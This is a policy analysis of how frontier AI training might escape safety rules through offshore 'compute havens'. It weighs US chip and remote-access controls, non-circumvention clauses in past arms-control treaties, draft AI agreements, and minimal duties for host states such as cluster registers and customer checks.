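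An analyst at the brokerage CGS International expected investment to slow into 2027, particularly in Malaysia and Thailand, because companies would wait to see how BIS handled licences. She thought demand from local businesses and governments would sustain the wider data-centre market. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* also reports that Capital Economics expected the US Congress to add tougher measures to its annual defence bill in December, including compulsory chip tracking and further limits on remote access.

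In early December 2026 the rule had been in force for about two weeks, and companies could comment on it until 19 January 2027. The falls in share prices in Malaysia are evidence that investors expected the rule to reduce business, but much weaker evidence of how many chips Chinese companies will lose. Tencent's warning that training would slow down is better evidence, though it is also a forecast. More useful figures will come after 17 February, when operators need their licences and it becomes possible to see whether Chinese companies leave, stay without permission or obtain approval.

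Singapore and Malaysia adjusted their public positions within days, without a treaty and apparently without any concession from Washington. Nobody can yet tell whether they will hold these positions once attention moves elsewhere. Two weeks is also too short for a company to build a data centre in a country that BIS has not listed.

### What the November rule leaves open

The rule leaves a surprising gap in the United States, which has more computing power than any other country. It is meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies, but it covers only exports and transfers abroad, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia without a licence under this rule. The Straits Times doubts that the big American cloud companies would take the risk, and Chinese companies had mostly preferred Southeast Asia anyway. A rental in Virginia would at least keep the machines within reach of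 American officials.

An exemption for *commercial recommender systems*, the programs that choose which products or videos to show each user, could matter more. It excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, and the supplier has to file a report with BIS to use the exemption. If ByteDance used its rented capacity in Johor only to recommend TikTok videos, it would need no licence under the remote access control. But the same chips can train a language model when the recommendation work is light. To detect this, the operator would have to monitor what its customer runs, and many cloud contracts are designed to prevent that.

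Companies might also escape the licence requirement by genuinely moving their headquarters, because it depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Some Chinese companies have moved their headquarters to Singapore to reduce the risk from tensions with the United States, a practice known as "Singapore-washing". The drafters seem to have anticipated such moves, since the customer checks also cover ownership and control by people in restricted countries. Holland & Knight interprets this as a broad definition of a parent company, but BIS has yet to apply it to a company that has genuinely moved.

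The rule also restricts companies that nobody accuses of helping China. One part bars foreign factories from making advanced chips for designers without American approval, to keep Chinese companies from having their designs made abroad. Holland & Knight says Israeli designers can't use one of the two routes to approval and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. The Diffusion Rule lost support because it restricted friendly countries, and similar complaints could lead BIS to narrow the new rule after the comment period.

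A safety agreement would have most of these problems and would also have to cover American companies. Rules extending the November controls to them would be easy to draft, because the customer checks, the licences and the power to list a host already exist. Adopting those rules would be politically difficult, because the government would have to threaten its own leading developers with the loss of chips, and the present administration has exempted those developers from even the licences it requires of everyone else in the five countries.

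### The threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November, one day after the rule took effect, President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres overseas. Such a tax would be the first of these measures to target American companies that move computing power abroad. A week later, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer said it was unclear how his comments would become policy. By early December, no proposal with a tax rate or a definition had appeared.

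A tax would discourage American developers from using havens, whatever its purpose, because it would add to *M*, the cost of moving in the developer's choice described earlier. A 5% tax on a $10 billion data centre in the Gulf would be $500 million. That is more than the $350 million advantage that the UAE had over the United States before the war with Iran, but less than half of the $1.25 billion that a developer could save by escaping a 60-day testing delay. A tax of that size would therefore change ordinary decisions about where to build but might not stop a developer with a strong reason to avoid a rule.

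A developer could also avoid a tax on building data centres by renting them. For example, an American company could train its models in a data centre owned by G42. To prevent this, the tax would also have to cover spending on foreign computing power, which is harder to define because companies buy cloud services for many purposes.

The tax might weaken Washington's position in host countries. American law reaches many foreign data centres because American companies operate them, and a tax would encourage local owners to replace them. Reactions in The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* point in that direction. David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, called unpredictable American policy a risk but also "a tremendous opportunity" for the Gulf. The head of a Saudi company that cools data centres said he would welcome restrictions on his American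 competitors, although he didn't expect them to go that far.

The threat also conflicts with the rule issued a day earlier. The November rule gives American companies an advantage in Southeast Asia by sparing them the licences that local companies need, while the tax would penalise them for using it. American policy changed direction several times in the 18 months between the announcement that BIS would drop the Diffusion Rule and the threat of a tax. Most companies need longer than that to build a data centre, so a host government deciding whether to enforce American rules has to guess which of them will still exist when its data centres open.

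## Non-circumvention clauses in treaties and draft AI agreements

The US government rewrote its chip rules several times in two years, and any later administration could do so again. Governments that wanted steadier protection against havens could put a *non-circumvention clause* in a treaty, forbidding members from evading the rules through third states or other indirect means.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets the general rules for treaties, a treaty "does not create either obligations or rights for a third State without its consent". If fifty states agree by treaty to ban untested training, a state that stays out does not breach the treaty by hosting an untested run. The UN Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, because each accepted that power when it joined, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can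 each veto a resolution.

The fifty members can still promise not to sell chips to the outsider, not to let their own companies train models there and not to buy what it produces. The outsider stays free to host the training run but may lack the means to do so. Most non-circumvention clauses similarly restrict members' dealings with outsiders.

Unlike non-parties, states in the lower tier of a tiered agreement have joined it, so Article 34 doesn't protect them. They lack duties only because the negotiators wrote none for them. A clause that starts with "each Party" would bind Malaysia as fully as the United States, while one that starts with "each Party with a frontier developer" would leave Malaysia out.

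### What existing clauses forbid

Under Article I of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers promise "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" other states to acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article II, the other members promise not to make or receive them. Neither article plainly stops one non-nuclear member from helping another. An AI agreement that copied Article I word for word would have the same gap, so a lower-tier state could help its neighbour host a prohibited run without breaking any promise.

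Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, every member promises never to help "anyone" do what the convention prohibits, which rules out helping non-members too. But a ban on helping is much harder to apply to a government that merely ignores the prohibited activity than to one that takes part in it.

**Supplying without safeguards.** Article III.2 of the NPT bars every member from providing nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for producing it, to a non-nuclear state unless the material comes under safeguards, the accounting and inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A buyer outside the NPT only has to accept inspection of what it buys. For years this let a country run an inspected reactor on imported fuel and an uninspected plant next door. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal association of exporting countries, began to require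 inspection of all the buyer's nuclear material. In 2008 it exempted India at American urging, much as Washington later made an exception for the United Arab Emirates.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets stricter transfer rules for more dangerous chemicals. Members may transfer the most dangerous ones only to other members, which may not pass them on. They may sell common industrial chemicals to non-members, but the buyer's government must first certify who will use the chemicals and for what, and promise that they will not be re-exported. A similar scale for AI might apply the looser rule to a single graphics card and the stricter one to a cluster of 50,000 chips.

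The closest thing to a pure non-circumvention clause is Article XII of SALT II, the 1979 arms-control treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each side undertook "not to circumvent the provisions of this Treaty, through any other state or states", or in any other manner. The Soviet Union had wanted a ban on transferring weapons technology to allies. The United States refused, accepted this vaguer wording, and told its NATO allies that existing cooperation would continue. The treaty never entered into force, so neither side's reading of the clause was tested.

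The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union was clearer. Article IX barred each country from transferring missile-defence systems to other states or deploying them "outside its national territory". The AI equivalent would be a ban on offshore training, but unlike the missiles, which the two governments owned, most frontier models belong to private companies.

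A government can also impose duties that apply to a person or a product abroad. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to apply its criminal law against chemical weapons to its citizens anywhere in the world, so a British chemist who makes a nerve agent in a non-member state commits a crime under British law. This requirement covers only "natural persons", not companies. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

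Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers developers that sell models in Europe and providers of AI systems whose output people use in the EU. The legislators explained in the preamble that the second rule is meant to prevent circumvention. But Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before release. A company could therefore train a model in the Gulf and use it only there, for its own research, without having any duties under the act.

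### Three proposals for AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the text of the treaty that MIRI advocates. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility.

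MIRI's draft is almost the reverse of a tiered design. Every member has heavy duties, but a council that starts with only the United States and China makes the decisions by consensus. Other members may suggest amendments, but the council doesn't have to adopt them. The draft has no lower tier that could become a haven, so the only possible havens are states outside the agreement and members that cheat.

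The draft has separate rules for outsiders:

- *Chips.* Only members may own or operate AI chips that could help build superintelligence. Members normally approve chip sales to one another and refuse sales to outsiders. Sales of chip-making equipment need the council's consensus even between members, because a state could join, build factories and then withdraw.
- *Remote access.* Outsiders may still rent chips in a member's data centre, where inspectors monitor their use. Scher and colleagues say members could ban this too.
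- *Research.* Members may not assist prohibited research by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, among other things. The clause is meant for cases such as a company in one country whose employee, in a second, operates chips in a third. Each state would answer for its own part.
- *Consequences.* Members may respond to a project that threatens to build superintelligence with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort they may sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, including in a state that never joined.

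MIRI's *Summary* would not require members to enforce the ban against non-members, but they would have to help, or at least not obstruct, members that do. MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services developed outside the agreement, and says that researchers who move to a non-member state to escape the rules should risk arrest.

MIRI describes the treaty's research duties as travelling "with people and organizations", but the text is weaker. It requires each member to police entities "within its jurisdiction", and the limits on training use the same phrase. Each member's own law would determine whether that includes a foreign subsidiary or a citizen who has emigrated. A member with a narrow view of its jurisdiction could let its companies train abroad and still claim full compliance.

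The article on force is also where Article 34 matters most. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but a non-member they bombed would not have agreed to this, so the strike's legality would depend on the UN Charter. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence and argue that AI threats move too fast to wait for. The charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that a training run comes close to one.

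*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a milder scheme, in which governments would regulate their own companies and an International AI Organization would certify the governments. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified places, and could refuse to export specialised chips to them. The organisation could make both bans a condition of certification, so each newly certified country would enlarge the market closed to uncertified ones.

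Aviation already works roughly like this. The United States checks whether other governments supervise their airlines to international standards, and airlines from a country that fails can't add flights to American cities. The United States downgraded Malaysia in 2019 and restored its rating in 2022. But a product made with AI is harder to recognise at the border than an aircraft. Customs officers could hardly tell whether a designer in an uncertified country had used a model to draw a pair of shoes, so the import ban would work much better for AI services than for goods.

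In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on Article III of the NPT. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country until an international agency had found that it complied with safeguards on frontier training. Belfield asks why supplier states would sell chips to a "compute haven" that undercut their own security and companies. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take an active part, and the restricted chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips.

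He would build up to this in stages. Supplier states would first give each chip an identity number and record its transfers, which could begin with reports from only six companies. They would then make holders responsible for missing chips, and later require hardware features such as location checks. They would make sales depend on safeguards only in the last stage.

Belfield's condition fits a tiered agreement unusually well. A lower-tier state could keep its vote and owe nothing under the treaty, but it would have to accept safeguards before it could buy 100,000 chips. The condition would not affect a country with no large data centre. Kyoto's fixed list of capped countries went out of date as economies grew, whereas this condition would apply to any lower-tier state once it sought to buy that many chips.

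### Three cases

The clauses look different when applied to particular havens. Suppose a state with no AI duties is the scene of three events:

1. An American company that must test its models at home trains an untested one there, through a local subsidiary.
2. A local operator rents 20,000 chips to a developer from another state with no duties.
3. A local trader buys 1,000 chips as if for its own use and sends them to a buyer that may not have them.

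| Clause or proposal | Company trains offshore | Operator rents out chips | Trader re-exports chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on helping | Only if the home government helps | Only if a member knowingly helps | Only if a member knowingly helps |
| Condition on supply | Yes, for new chips, if the condition covers testing | Yes, for new chips, if the condition covers customers or testing | Yes, if it bans resale |
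| SALT II wording | Only clearly if the home government arranged it | No | Only if a member arranged it |
| Law that follows people and companies | Yes | Only if the operator or customer belongs to a member state | Only if the trader does |
| Law that follows the product | Yes, once the company sells the model in a member state | Same | Yes, if export law covers resale |
| Scher and colleagues | Yes, by denying chips; unclear for the subsidiary itself | Yes, for new chips | Yes, by tracking every transfer |
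| Trager and colleagues | Yes, by denying chips and markets | Yes, by the same means | Yes, and a certified state that allowed it could lose its certificate |
| Belfield | Yes, unless the host accepts safeguards | Same | Yes, by tracking chips |

The SALT II wording covers the least, although it is the purest non-circumvention clause. It binds governments, while the companies and traders in the cases recorded so far have mostly acted on their own behalf. Negotiators could close much of this gap by requiring each member state to prevent circumvention by any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

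That duty would cover the American company in the first case, even without the host's cooperation. It would not cover the rented chips in the second, because neither the chips' owner nor the customer renting them comes from a state with duties. The only useful link to such a state is the company that made the chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access uses this link, but its conditions concern the customer's nationality. A supply condition for a safety agreement would have to depend on what the customer trains.

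Supply conditions remain weakest against chips already delivered, but Belfield thinks losing access to new chips would soon hurt companies that want to stay at the frontier, because they need each new generation.

The main difficulty with the trader is knowing whether it resells the chips. A certificate promising no resale is reliable only if the signer is honest, and the shell companies in the diversion cases signed many false statements. Belfield's location checks would be harder to cheat. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply, which takes longer if the chip is farther away than it should be. The checks wouldn't help with existing chips that lack the feature.

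### Objections

The World Trade Organization's main agreement on goods forbids most bans on imports and exports, and many likely hosts, including Malaysia and the UAE, are members. China filed a WTO complaint about the American chip controls in December 2022. Governments can plead an exception for essential security interests, and since 2019 the WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases, so a government that loses can stall by appealing. Trading partners can still retaliate in either case.

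It would be better to write the clause so that it would probably survive a WTO challenge. In 1998 the WTO's judges ruled against an American import ban on shrimp caught without devices that protect sea turtles, because the United States had applied it unfairly. In 2001 they accepted a revised version that let other countries use equally effective methods. A similar AI clause would admit any model that had passed equivalent tests, whatever country it came from. The Montreal Protocol made a similar allowance for non-members that followed its controls.

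*Suppliers outside the agreement.* Conditions on supply fail if another supplier will sell without them. Pakistan never joined the NPT, and its scientist A. Q. Khan sold equipment for enriching uranium to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A company in Malaysia, an NPT member, made parts for the Libyan order. The parts travelled through Dubai until investigators intercepted a shipment in 2003. Malaysia passed a comprehensive export-control law in 2010.

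Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But his five supplier countries don't include China, and he thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one with China in it. Havens could turn to Chinese chips as those improve, just as they could under the American controls. He also considered diversion small and insignificant in 2024, before Epoch AI published its much larger estimate of smuggling into China.

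Taiwan raises a different difficulty, because most governments don't recognise it as a state that could sign. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections through a separate arrangement with the agency and the United States, and they suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

*Subsidiaries.* Host governments may resist a duty that follows a company into its foreign subsidiaries. In June 1982 the Reagan administration ordered foreign subsidiaries of American companies to stop supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France and others told the companies to honour their contracts, a Dutch court held that the order didn't bind a Dutch subsidiary, and Washington withdrew it in November. Those governments were allies with their own reasons to want the pipeline, but a haven earning large fees from hosting might resist harder.

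Lower-tier states could promise in the treaty not to obstruct such orders. This would be a small burden unless they planned to be havens. The home government can also act against the parent company, which is on its own territory, without sending any order abroad.

A developer in an outside state could publish its model's weights online. Members could not enforce an import ban against a free download, and anyone could run the copies. MIRI's draft accepts that existing weights cannot be recalled. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025, many of them with public weights.

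The draft instead limits further training of such models to 10²³ FLOP, on the assumption that large changes need monitored clusters. But by the draft's own assumptions, 16 H100s, the largest cluster that escapes monitoring, can perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days and reach the cap in about 73. Modest retraining would therefore be easy to hide. Supply conditions are more useful earlier, when they can keep an outside developer from training a dangerous model.

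Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years. The largest cluster that escapes the November 2026 rule could then finish in less than five months, instead of more than ten years. A single invention can also speed up this decline. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold.

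MIRI's proposed treaty would restrict research on better algorithms and more efficient chips. It would also let the director-general tighten thresholds immediately for up to thirty days, after which the council must agree. Belfield expects frontier training runs to keep growing, with runs of 10²⁹ operations possible by 2030, and concedes that his proposals would lose much of their purpose if training became much cheaper. MIRI and Belfield propose different measures because they have different aims. Controlling chips may keep havens from the newest models for many years, but it can't keep their models below any fixed level of danger indefinitely.

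### How quickly members could leave

If an outsider gets the chips anyway, members that keep their limits may fall behind it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses this possibility to work out how much notice a member should have to give before withdrawing. The agreement is between China and the NATO countries and caps the computing power of each training run. In the scenario, an outside state that was far behind acquires enough chips for a run at the cap and starts to build a data centre.

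Finke assumes that members have about four months to respond, the fastest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far. If a member gave notice on the day an outsider began construction, a four-month notice period would free it from the cap at about the time the outsider could first catch up. Under the twelve-month period in MIRI's draft, the member would have to respect the cap for another eight months while the outsider overtook it.

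| Agreement | Notice before withdrawal |
|---|---|
| New START, Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months |
| START I | 6 months |
| Paris Agreement, MIRI's draft | 12 months |

Four months is shorter than the notice period in about 70% of 86 agreements in a survey that Finke cites. The NPT requires three months' notice, although Finke's appendix gives six.

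The calculation assumes that members notice the construction at once. If satellite analysts took two months to recognise the site, a member would still be bound for two months after it opened. Members could also have more time than calculated, because four months is a record and most data centres take far longer to build. Renting existing chips takes only weeks, so a notice period of this length would not help against an outside developer that leased a finished cluster.

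Finke also assumes that members can't reliably prevent or predict the outsider's purchases. Better control of chip supply would therefore justify a longer notice period, and without any such outsider Finke would include no right to withdraw. Without that right, a member might try Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks a non-signatory getting close to the lead might qualify. But Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and a clause about havens in the agreement would be good evidence that they had foreseen this change.

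A short notice period makes it easier for a member to become a haven. A state could join, buy 100,000 chips on the terms offered to members, and leave four months later with the chips still running. MIRI's draft requires a departing state to give up or disable its large clusters before the twelve-month notice period ends. Supplier states could get a similar result by contract. US civilian nuclear trade agreements already let the United States demand its equipment back if the buyer ends IAEA safeguards.

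## Minimal duties for states in the lower tier

Most non-circumvention clauses apply to a chip's maker or a developer's home government and place no duty on the host state. Negotiators could close this gap with *minimal duties*, small obligations that every member accepts, even those with no AI industry. The table lists five. The costs are rough judgements because governments have little experience running such schemes for AI chips.

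| Duty | Haven it addresses | Likely cost | What the state needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register clusters above a set size | Places to train; computing power for hire | Small: a yearly form from each operator | A law, a register and a few staff who can spot a false return |
| Make data centres check their customers | Computing power for hire | Moderate, and mostly borne by operators, who may lose business | Company records that show real owners; a regulator that audits |
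| Require permits to re-export chips | Routes for chips | Small for the government; delays for honest traders | Customs officers who can recognise an AI server |
| Admit inspectors | All three | A few visits a year, but a real concession of sovereignty | Legal power to enter private buildings |
| Refuse training that a bound state would bar | Places to train | The whole hosting fee | Contact with regulators in bound states; power to stop a run |

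### Registering clusters

Malaysia's planned data-centre law would create something close to a chip register, although the government doesn't expect to put the bill to parliament until 2027. Operators would declare only chips that fall under American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). That scope suits a government mainly worried about Washington. A register for a safety agreement would have to count every advanced chip, or a developer could avoid it by buying Chinese ones.

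Officials also need a way to catch false returns. Malaysia wants to compare chip imports with electricity use, but Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* explains that this is only a crude check, because chips differ in how much computing power they provide per watt. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000 watts. Ten megawatts could therefore supply about 14,000 H100s or 10,000 B200s, and the B200s would provide about 60% more computing power. Cooling and other equipment also use electricity, which makes the estimate less certain.

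Serial numbers would work better, as the Megaspeed case shows. An official with a list of serial numbers and locations could have picked ten of Megaspeed's chips at random and asked to see them. If the roughly 50,000 chips that Nvidia couldn't find were really missing, there was a 99% chance that at least one of the ten would have been absent. Megaspeed had subsidiaries in several countries, so the governments of those countries would have had to compare registers. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, hasn't said whether operators must report serial numbers.

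The law also has to bind the owners of servers, as well as the owners of the data centres that house them. Many data centres rent floor space and power to customers who bring their own servers, an arrangement called *colocation*, and the owner of the building may know little about who uses the chips.

### Knowing the customer

The data centre that hosted the Chinese developer in Malaysia knew who was behind the local company on the contract, so a duty to identify customers would have achieved little unless the data centre also had to report the *beneficial owner* (the person or company that ultimately controls the customer) to a regulator that could audit its records.

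The November 2026 American rule has useful wording on knowledge. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier "knows" of a prohibited use if it is aware of a high probability of it. A data centre under the same standard couldn't protect itself by not asking how customers use its computing power.

Customers can also divide their business among several providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which each provider counts the chip-hours a customer uses and raises a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a regulatory threshold. The provider doesn't need to see the customer's data or code.

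Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million H100-hours. If the developer in Malaysia had 2,400 H100s, it would have used half of that after two months and set off a warning. It could have avoided this by training for a few weeks in one data centre, then copying the partly trained model to another and continuing there. Only a regulator that added up the H100-hours used across data centres would notice.

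A legal duty to report could help data centre operators as well as burden them, because it would normally override their confidentiality agreements. Most operators in Malaysia have signed such agreements, which is partly why the trade ministry has no details of their Chinese customers. The duty would also help the government. Before the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, Johari said that if the company's Malaysian unit was buying chips for its own data centres, he couldn't see which law he would use to investigate it, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

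Under a safety agreement, data centres would also have to ask their largest customers what they train, because an American company would pass any nationality check.

### Permits for re-export

Malaysia introduced its permits in July 2025 without passing a new law. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), a statement from the trade ministry, relies on Section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers goods that aren't on the country's list of controlled items. An exporter must give at least 30 days' notice if it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will misuse the goods. The ministry described the measure as a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to the list.

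This probably explains why customs officers can seize servers that lack a permit while the government says it has no specific law against re-exporting chips. It also means that, although the ministry announced that all exports of these chips need a permit, a trader could argue in court that Section 12 applies only to people who knew or suspected something. Adding the chips to the list would remove that argument.

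The permits have had mixed results. Customs officers seized 102 servers in 2026, so the rule gave them grounds to act. But the rack of Nvidia chips that turned up in Shanghai had gone to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, several months after the permits began. Either it left Malaysia without anyone stopping it or it never entered the country.

A border permit can't control chips that never cross the border, such as most of those Nvidia bills to Singapore. The duty would have to cover *brokering*, in which a company arranges a sale between two other countries. Small states could meet it fairly cheaply if suppliers told them who was buying. According to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*, Johari has asked the United States for that information and says he hasn't seen documents showing that any data-centre tenant re-exported chips.

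### Admitting inspectors

Singapore already lets foreign officials in when it chooses to, as it did at Megaspeed. Head Topics reports that on 17 November 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help with further American checks on companies in Singapore. The same day, Singapore and the United States agreed to work on practical arrangements to keep Singapore's users supplied with American technology. Singapore hasn't offered the same access to an international body or to governments that don't supply its chips.

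Inspectors could confirm that chips are where the register places them, but finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against a customer who disguises the work.

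Even perfect software would show only that someone was training a model, which would help enforce a pause or a cap but not a testing duty.

The host would need officials who can act on what inspectors find. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues reviewed, almost every body that evaluates AI lacks the power to act on its findings.

### Refusing training that a bound state would bar

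A host state wouldn't need its own testing laboratory to carry out this duty. It could tell data centres to refuse any very large training job unless the developer showed a certificate from a regulator in a bound state.

Malaysia did something similar with its notice about Megaspeed and the six other blacklisted companies. Washington drew up the list, and Malaysia's investment agency only had to pass it on to data centres, according to The Straits Times. The ministry threatened action against anyone who broke the law, but it's unclear which Malaysian law an operator would break by ignoring the notice.

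Refusal is the only one of the five duties that directly takes away a haven's income. In the earlier example, the small state would have to give up a $100 million fee, so a haven would be most tempted to break this duty. It can't be tested against a real case, because no developer is known to have moved a frontier training run to escape a safety duty. The duty also depends on the upper tier having rules worth copying, and in 2026 the United States had no federal testing duty for a host to apply.

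Negotiators would have to settle whose prohibitions host states must enforce. If hosts refuse only the training runs that the developer's own state has barred, a developer from the lower tier can train anywhere in the lower tier. If hosts refuse runs that any bound state would bar, they have to follow the strictest member, and they may reasonably object to enforcing a law that the other bound states rejected. The agreement would need a common minimum set of prohibitions.

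### A state's tier or a cluster's size

A duty can apply to every state in a tier or to any facility above a certain size. If it applies to every state, Malawi would have to set up the same register as Malaysia, although it might have nothing to put in it. If it applies to facilities, Malawi would need little more than a short law until someone built a large cluster there. A duty on facilities would also cover data centres of that size in the upper tier.

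Under a facility trigger, the size threshold determines who bears the burden. The table compares three thresholds from American rules and MIRI's draft treaty. The prices assume $25,000 a chip, and the times assume that chips run at 40% of their rated speed. The 758 figure comes from a limit on renting to Chinese companies, so a registration duty would use the number but not the rest of that rule.

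| Threshold | Cluster size | Price of the chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Who would have to register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 16 H100s | $400,000 | About 500 years | Universities, hospitals, banks and start-ups in many countries |
| US remote access rule, 2026 | About 758 H100s | $19 million | About 10½ years | Cloud companies and national research centres |
| US executive order, 2023 (since revoked) | About 100,000 H100s | $2.5 billion | About a month | A few of the largest AI companies |

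MIRI chose such a low threshold because its treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and 758 H100s could finish one in less than six weeks. An agreement that required tests only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations could exempt most small clusters. A threshold of 100,000 H100s would still be too high for such an agreement, because 50,000 could reach 10²⁶ operations in two months. A threshold between 1,000 and 10,000 seems reasonable, with a rule that counts linked sites together.

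Scher and colleagues would also start above 16 H100-equivalents. Governments would monitor every cluster above 1,000 by the tenth day and every cluster above 100 by the hundredth, then spend up to two years tracking the rest. Small clusters are hard to find by their electricity use. Ansari notes that the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is less than many large supermarkets use. Scher and colleagues would also investigate heavy users of electricity such as aluminium smelters and desalination plants, and the Gulf has some of the largest of both.

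A threshold of 758 or 1,000 would do little about diversion. If the 72 servers that Malaysia seized in June 2026 held eight chips each, the shipment contained only 576 chips, and chips packed for shipping don't form a cluster. To address diversion, permits would have to apply to single servers.

Nuclear inspections combine the two triggers. Every non-nuclear member of the NPT must accept safeguards, but roughly a hundred states with little or no nuclear material have a *small quantities protocol*, which suspends most of the procedures. Under the current version, a state must report its nuclear material, tell the International Atomic Energy Agency when it decides to build a nuclear facility, and admit inspectors if asked. Saudi Arabia agreed to give up its protocol in 2024, while it was building its first research reactor. An AI agreement could similarly require a one-page declaration from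 most members, and full duties from a state once it approved a large computing cluster.

### What the nine American partners promised

Several host states signed the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, so it might look like a set of minimal duties. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text. The United States and its nine partners declare a "common understanding" that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is essential to their economic security. They define sensitive technologies as those whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy systems and communications networks.

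The signatories' closest thing to a duty is a clause reaffirming "the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies". Each government sets its own policies, so a state with no rule on large clusters has nothing to enforce. The text does not require signatories to register, check, license, inspect or refuse anything. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the signatories will work together to stop smuggling, but that is a generous reading of the clause.

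One of the five proposed working groups covers security and resilience, and another covers "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs". Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* describes a planned group that would create economic hubs to attract AI investment. Future groups could agree on real duties, but the published list has more about encouraging data centres than overseeing them.

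Signing didn't protect Singapore. A day later BIS named it as a diversion risk, along with four countries that hadn't signed.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has persuaded nearly every country to accept minimum standards against money laundering. The G7 countries set it up in 1989. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 recommendations, mostly through regional bodies. The recommendations, which aren't a treaty, call on governments to take steps such as making banks identify their customers and ensuring that officials can find out who owns a company.

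Experts from other countries review each jurisdiction's laws and judge whether they work in practice. If the reviewers find serious weaknesses, the FATF can put the country on its public "grey list" and agree on a plan of reforms with it. A few countries, most recently North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, are on a harsher "black list". The FATF can't fine anyone, but banks do much of the enforcing by asking customers from listed countries more questions or refusing to deal with them.

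Studies suggest that this pressure changes laws. Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) found that banks moved money away from listed countries and that listing made countries more likely to criminalise terrorist financing. Kida and Paetzold's International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its annual output. But Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro's *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (2017) found no general effect of listing on cross-border bank flows, so the size of the penalty is uncertain.

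Better laws haven't always changed behaviour. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies, asking for a company whose owner nobody could trace. Nearly half of the replies didn't ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. In *Anti-money laundering*, Ronald Pol (2020) estimates that the anti-money-laundering system recovers less than 0.1% of criminal money, though any estimate of criminal money is partly a guess. A Malaysian data centre that checks customers' company papers could face the same problem as a bank, since a shell company's papers may be in order.

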